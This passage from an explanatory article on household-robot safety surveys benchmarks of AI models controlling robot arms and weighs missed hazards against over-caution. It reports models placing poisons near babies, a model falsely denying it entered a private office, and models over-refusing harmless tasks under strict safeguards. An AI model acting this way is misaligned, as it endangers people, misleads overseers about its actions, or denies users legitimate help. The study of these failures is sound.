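A short note can leave out something the model did take into account, so the first row may overstate how often models overlooked the danger. But models failed to mention the hazard in 70.0% of harmful episodes where no person or animal was at risk, compared with only 14.9% of those where a baby was. A robot may be more likely to overlook the danger of a hot pan when setting it down on a laptop than when setting it down on a child.

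In 67.6% of its harmful episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 identified a danger but went ahead, sometimes guarding against the wrong one. For example, it placed medicine beside a baby while taking care to keep the robot's arm away from the baby. Similarly, a robot could carry a pan slowly to avoid spilling the oil, then offer someone the hot handle.

In scenes where something hot could burn a person or an animal, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon never caused harm, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 64.6% of episodes and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 79.2%. The original instructions in these scenes name the victim, as in a request to put a frying pan on a baby. The strongest models did much worse when the harm was less obvious. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 94.7% of the poisoning episodes, where the task was to put medicine or a cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten. A request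 to hand a pan to an adult looks as ordinary as these tasks do, even if the pan is hot.

LBJ-Bench tests whether a model detects a visible danger and acts on it, not whether it can infer a hidden property. Every hazard is visible from the start, and objects in the simulator have no temperature, so a hot pan is one that starts on a lit burner. A model that ignores a flame is unlikely to be cautious with a pan that might be hot, but a model that passes might still hand over a hot pan from a burner that is off.

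Asking the models to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference. They caused harm in 41.0% of episodes with this step and 39.5% without it. A reminder that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The standard prompt already told the models they were in a real home, because without that sentence they often called the baby a doll.

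The results suggest a simple remedy, which is to ask the model about risk separately and have ordinary software block the arm if it answers yes. Most models would have caught most of the dangers this way. But Chang and colleagues asked the question only about dangerous scenes, so their results don't show how many harmless tasks this check would block.

Models made 88% of their refusals before the arm had moved, when stopping is easiest because the robot isn't holding anything. The benchmark checks only for the particular harm in each scene, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that stopped later left its load somewhere safe.

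VLAs can't refuse in words, so Chang and colleagues counted standing still as the nearest equivalent. Of the eight VLAs they tested, only the original OpenVLA stood still, in 4.4% of dangerous episodes, and it also failed every safe task. The others caused little harm mostly because they couldn't do what the instruction asked. After extra training on harmless demonstrations, π0.5 went from completing 19.4% of the safe tasks to 38.9%, and its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%.

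Refusals are rare on real robot arms too. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, controlled two-armed robots. The models explicitly refused on safety grounds in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A model that declines one unsafe request may not decline another.

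### From written scenarios to a simulated robot

Describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do can miss such failures. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a December 2026 Anthropic study by Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models almost always behaved well when they answered in writing, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

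Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. A robot has to discover that there is a toddler in the room, which a written scenario would simply state. LBJ-Bench supplied the same picture for both the question and the task, so the gap it found was between judging and acting. In the Anthropic comparison, the models also had to work out what was there. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30 in 100 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in homes. The comparison does show that a model's good written answer about hot pans and children is weak evidence of what it will do when it controls a robot arm.

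In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. False reports like this matter when a robot stops halfway through a task, because it has to report what it has left behind. If it wrongly says that the burner is off, someone may put a tea towel on it. Wherever possible, the report should come from the hob's controls or a sensor instead of the model.

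### When the temperature is known

Even an exact temperature reading doesn't ensure a safe plan. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for perception by giving language models a written list of every object and its properties. The list includes a stove burner's temperature, for example, so a model can work out whether wiping the burner is safe.

The study tested models in two ways. First, each model judged 1,000 single actions, half of them safe. Then it planned 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in kitchens with about 12 potential hazards each. A text-based simulator carried out each plan and checked for hazards along the way and at the end. Every task had a safe plan, so the models never needed to decline one.

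| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions recognised | Plans without a hazard, basic prompt | Plans without a hazard, most help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 37.5% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 31.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 28.0% | 50.8% |

The most helpful prompt included safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, and had the model check its first draft for hazards and revise it. All four models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

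Models score lower on planning than on judging partly because a safe plan must avoid every hazard. If a model avoids each of 12 hazards 91.8% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 0.918¹², or 36%, of its plans will be free of hazards. Qwen3-32B's 28.0% isn't far below that. The same calculation gives 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored only 37.5% with the basic prompt and 84.8% with the most help. The calculation is rough, partly because the planning test includes minor hazards, such as an open cupboard, that may be easy to overlook. Still, Gemini 3 Pro seems to have been able to recognize most of the hazards but needed prompting to check for them. The prompt for judging single actions included a safety reminder that the basic planning prompt lacked.

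Even with the most help, the nine models in the study failed to deal with 57% of the hazards they met. They corrected the problem in 32% of cases, for instance by washing a dirty plate, and used a safer object in 11%. Swapping objects is an easy alternative to declining. If someone needs a frying pan and doesn't mind which, the robot can leave the one on the hob and fetch another from the cupboard.

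The plans also left hazards behind. Of the unsafe plans that Gemini 3 Pro made with the most help, 62% failed because of something that remained after the task, such as a burner left on. Farag and colleagues tested planners that finished their tasks. A robot that stops halfway has even more to put right, so it should run the same final check as one that finishes: the burners are off, nothing is left on the heat, and the pan is out of a child's reach.

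## What does too much caution cost?

A filter that refuses every pan catches all the hot ones but also refuses all the cold ones. If a filter instead groups similar-looking cases into cells and makes one decision per cell, how much better it can do is limited by the *overlap*, Mootz and colleagues' measure of how many safe cases share a cell with a hazard.

Suppose a robot has records of 1,000 pans, 50 of them hot, and can sort them into cells only by where they stood:

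| Where the pan stood | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| On a lit ring | 30 | 40 |
| On an unlit ring | 20 | 360 |
| On a shelf | 0 | 550 |

The filter can avoid missing a hot pan only by refusing every cell that contains one. It then also refuses the 400 cold pans in those cells, and no filter of this kind can refuse fewer. A filter that refuses those two cells and nothing else reaches the minimum exactly. If cell j holds aⱼ safe cases and bⱼ hazards, the overlap equals

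(sum of aⱼ over the cells where bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

Here the robot would have to refuse 400 of the 950 cold pans, or 42%. If a thermal sensor left only 20 cold pans in cells with a hot one, that number would fall to 20, or about 2%.

With the costs from the pan example, declining to hand over any of the 450 pans on the hob costs 9,000. Declining only the 70 on lit rings would reduce this to 5,400, but 20 people would get burnt. Using a trivet for all 450 costs 1,350 and burns nobody. The filter treats the same cold pans as hot whether the robot declines or uses a trivet, so most of the 9,000 comes from declining, not from failing to tell the pans apart.

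The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every pan had a cell to itself, the overlap would be zero, but that would not help the robot judge the next pan. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models whose cases fall into the same number of cells.

### Three filters with the same miss rate

Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block in a random position. The camera shows the block, but the readings of the ball's position and speed don't. When a filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. All three filters had thresholds that let through about 2% of hazards, and they differed in the representation they used:

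| What the filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| The planner's own representation | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| One trained for both planning and safety | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| A separate one trained only for safety | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The ball reached as many goals with the separate representation as with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. The other two filters prevented slightly more collisions, but partly by stopping the ball in more than 60% of the runs where it could have reached the goal.

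Those filters refused more often, but they didn't reliably refuse the hazardous actions. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter using the planner's representation made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, and in 484 pairs it refused both. It also let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3% for the separate filter. It could still meet its 2% target because that target covered all hazards, including the walls. A kitchen filter could refuse many harmless actions around knives and still let the robot hand over hot pans.

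Stricter targets make robots refuse many more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions refused rose from 30% to 67% with the planner's representation and from 16% to 28% with the separate one. These results come from a single simulated maze, so the exact figures may not carry over to other robots.

### Harmless tasks that robots don't do

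LBJ-Bench includes 12 harmless tasks, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way, and each VLM attempted each task three times. Chang and colleagues call a refusal of one of these tasks a *false refusal*, but they report only how many attempts succeeded. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 75.0% of its 36 attempts, so at most nine were false refusals. Some or all of the nine failed attempts may have been failures of skill, such as a poor grasp.

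Gemini 4 Argon completed 91.7% of the harmless attempts, the most of any model, and tied for the highest refusal rate on dangerous ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused far fewer dangerous tasks but completed only 83.3% of the harmless ones. One model can therefore be both more cautious and more useful than another, at least when the danger is visible.

A separate safety check may block many more harmless tasks. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge an action from a photograph. Of its 329 cases, 150 were harmless. In half of these, the photograph showed a hazard but the action avoided it, for example by moving a power strip away from a plant instead of watering the plant. The other half showed no hazard.

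Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of the harmless cases as risky. It was right in 58.4% of all cases, while a program that always answered "risky" would have been right in 54.4%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the cases. When Gemini checked household plans step by step, it caught 88% of the risky steps, but only 22% of its warnings were correct. A robot that stopped at every warning would have made three or four needless stops for each justified one.

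Choi and colleagues also trained two small models, called EMBGuard, to give fewer false alarms. The larger one judged 54.3% of the photographs correctly, slightly fewer than Gemini, so it must have missed more of the real risks.

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite bias, towards too little caution. On average, 13 models correctly approved 88.1% of safe instructions but flagged only 30.1% of dangerous ones. The test images show scenes that are harmless until the robot acts. For example, a robot can safely light a candle on a coffee table, but moving the lit candle to a windowsill beside curtains is dangerous.

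Models may be judging how dangerous the scene looks instead of what the action would do. That can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because Gemini must also have flagged at least two-thirds of the EMBGuard photographs with no hazard. The studies also used different prompts and mostly different models. A designer therefore can't assume that a model's false-alarm rate in one test will apply in a particular kitchen.

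### Safeguards that also block help

Some useful tasks closely resemble harmful ones. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, asked three vision-language models to plan the forces a robot arm should apply to a person. The harmful requests were to break a wrist, stab a man and strangle someone. The helpful ones were to set a dislocated wrist, make a surgical incision and massage a neck.

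The researchers then added a safeguard to the prompt. It quoted Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction, and it told the model to stop if its answer might break the rule. They also tested the safeguard on requests to grip a wrist or neck:

| Type of plan | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Helpful, before | Helpful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
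| Forces and twists | 53% | 19% | 50% | 39% |
| Grip strength | 67% | 1.7% | 91% | 45% |

The figures measure how often the models planned a substantial force or, for grips, any force. No robot carried out the plans, so a "helpful" plan might still have hurt the person. A household robot might also be right to refuse to make an incision.

Averages hide large differences between models. With the safeguard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from planning 73% of the helpful grips to none, while GPT-4.1 Mini still planned all the helpful ones and almost none of the harmful ones. All three models are old now, but the result suggests that designers should measure a safeguard's side effects separately for each model. The safeguard's wording probably contributed to the refusals, since almost any firm contact with an injured wrist might hurt. Asimov's rule also covers harm through inaction, but the prompt told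 the model to do nothing if it had any doubt.

Models can also be more cautious with a real robot than in simulation. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *LEASH* that some models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot, although they carried out similar tasks in simulation. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a test of dangerous requests, one agent running on GPT-6 Astra refused half of its toaster trials on a real robot, explaining that it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". None of the simulated agents that controlled the arm in the same ways gave this reason. The concern is reasonable, but a robot with only a camera could use it to refuse every task involving a toaster.

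A coarse measure of confidence can also make a robot too cautious. Derner tested a simplified version of CATWAY that asked a model about each instruction ten times and relied only on the vote. With the stated penalties, the robot must be about 95% sure that an instruction is clear rather than unsafe before carrying it out. If even unanimous votes are right only 90% of the time, no vote can reach that level. In two of six model configurations, the simplified version never carried out a clear instruction. Its average penalty on a set of smart-home instructions was 0.49, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for the full version, which also used graded scores.

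### Time

A robot can also lose time without refusing anything. In *GenerativeMPC* (2026), a mobile robot lowered its speed limit from 0.25 to 0.10 metres per second when it detected a person, and steered around them. It took 46 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 32 seconds without these precautions. The route was at least five metres long and would have taken at least 50 seconds at the lower limit, so the robot evidently slowed down for only part of it, which limited the delay.

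Safety checks by a large model can take longer than the task. Zhu and colleagues built a system that reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step, such as opening the gripper. In early tests with GPT-6 Luna, each review took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more reviews, adding over three minutes. They switched to a faster model that only scores a proposed action. The faster version reduced harm for all six planners they tested, and they report that it added little delay.

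### The freezing robot

When a robot considers many possible dangers at once, it may rule out every action. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might walk and rules out any path that might lead to a collision. If the crowd is dense enough, the robot rules out every path and stops, even though a safe one usually exists. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the areas the robot avoids around each person combine to block the whole route.

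Household tasks can stall in a similar way. If a task has 20 steps and the robot wrongly refuses each one 5% of the time, it will finish only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming the errors are independent and one refusal ends the task. The robot will do much better if it can try another way after a refusal, as the planner in the maze could.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person's path more accurately, which was the obvious remedy for freezing, doesn't address its cause. People in a crowd make room for one another, but a planner that predicts each person separately doesn't account for them making room for the robot. It could fail to find a path even with perfect predictions of where people would otherwise walk.

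Trautman's method predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, and gives more weight to paths in which they avoid each other. The tests covered 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

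Later methods have reduced freezing further. In *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), a robot predicted where it might get stuck and steered around that area, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. But the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that planners trained by trial and error still often freeze in crowds.

Expecting people to cooperate also helps a robot offer someone a pan safely. If it assumes that a person will grab the metal handle whatever the robot does, it can't find a safe way to offer the pan. If it expects an adult to respond to "Wait, the handle may be hot", it can put the pan on a trivet and let them fetch a cloth, though it shouldn't expect the same response from a toddler.

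### When people stop listening

False alarms can make a robot more dangerous if people learn to ignore its warnings. Hospital staff call this problem *alarm fatigue*. There seems to be no direct evidence yet of how often people ignore or switch off a household robot's safeguards, but a calculation shows that even a small effect would matter.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pans are hot, and the only protection is a spoken warning. A robot that warns only when its sensor flags a pan gives 215 warnings, 19 of them about hot pans, and misses one hot pan. If people heed 90% of its warnings, about 2.9 people get burnt. A robot that warns about every pan misses none but gives 980 false warnings. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of warnings people heed from 90% to below 85.5%, more people get burnt with the more cautious robot.

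A stricter safeguard can do less good than a looser one if people switch it off. If one safeguard prevents 95% of burns and a stricter one prevents 99%, the stricter one prevents fewer burns overall once more than about 4% of households disable it, assuming nobody disables the other. People may well be tempted to disable a safeguard that makes a robot refuse tasks. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused, and Kuzmenko and Shvai warn that outright refusals may undermine trust and cooperation.

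Extra questions can also create danger directly, as they did when Waymo's cars waited in the street for confirmation. A trivet avoids most of these problems because it works even when nobody is paying attention. If a robot uses a trivet for every pan that might be hot but gives a spoken warning only when the risk is fairly high, people have less reason to ignore the warnings.

### What a fair test reports

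A test that contains only cases where abstaining is correct, like the one by Yeke and colleagues, can't detect too much caution. A fair test also needs safe cases and more than one score.

Suppose a test uses 100 hot pans and 100 cold ones that look the same. With the sensor and the reliable person from the pan example, five simple policies would get these results:

| Policy | Hot pans handed over unprotected | Cold pans refused | Questions | Checks or trivets | Pans delivered safely |
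|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over every pan normally | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Decline every time | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decline if hot | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Check, then ask if flagged | 5 | 0 | 115 | 200 | 100 |
| Use a trivet every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A fair test reports missed hazards, false refusals, questions, time and completed tasks together. If it counted only missed hazards, a robot that refused to hand over any pan would score as well as one that used a trivet. Handing over every pan normally would look as good as asking first if only deliveries counted.

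A test should also separate caution from lack of skill. *HazardArena* (2026) does this with twin scenes that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. If a robot puts it on the tray but not on the stovetop, clumsiness is probably not the reason. Zhu and colleagues sort runs into harmful, safe and successful, and safe but incomplete. But in tasks that the robot should refuse, they count every run without harm as a success, so a robot that merely failed to pick up the object could get credit for caution.

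Matched pairs also show when a model gives the same answer to everything. GuardianBench pairs each image with one safe and one dangerous instruction, and its main score counts a pair only if the model judges both correctly. A model that always answers "safe" or always "unsafe" scores zero. The 13 models tested averaged 24.1%, though newer ones may do better.

Hidden properties need a different kind of test pair, because a test shouldn't require a model to tell a hot pan from a cold one in identical images. In some pairs, the robot should get evidence that distinguishes the pans, such as a thermal reading or a record of when the hob was last on, and the test should check whether it uses that evidence. In the others, the robot gets no such evidence, so it should respond to both pans the same way, and the test should score how that response affects the person and the task.

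Researchers should report results for safe and hazardous cases separately, because half the pans in a matched test are hot and far fewer may be hot at home. Under the policy of checking and then asking, the robot asks about 58% of the pans in the table. It would ask about roughly 22% of pans in a kitchen where 2% are hot.

The number of safe cases matters too. A robot that made no false refusals in 36 independent attempts could still wrongly refuse about 8% of safe tasks. Three attempts at each of 12 scenes provide even less evidence, because a robot that accepts a task once will probably accept it again.
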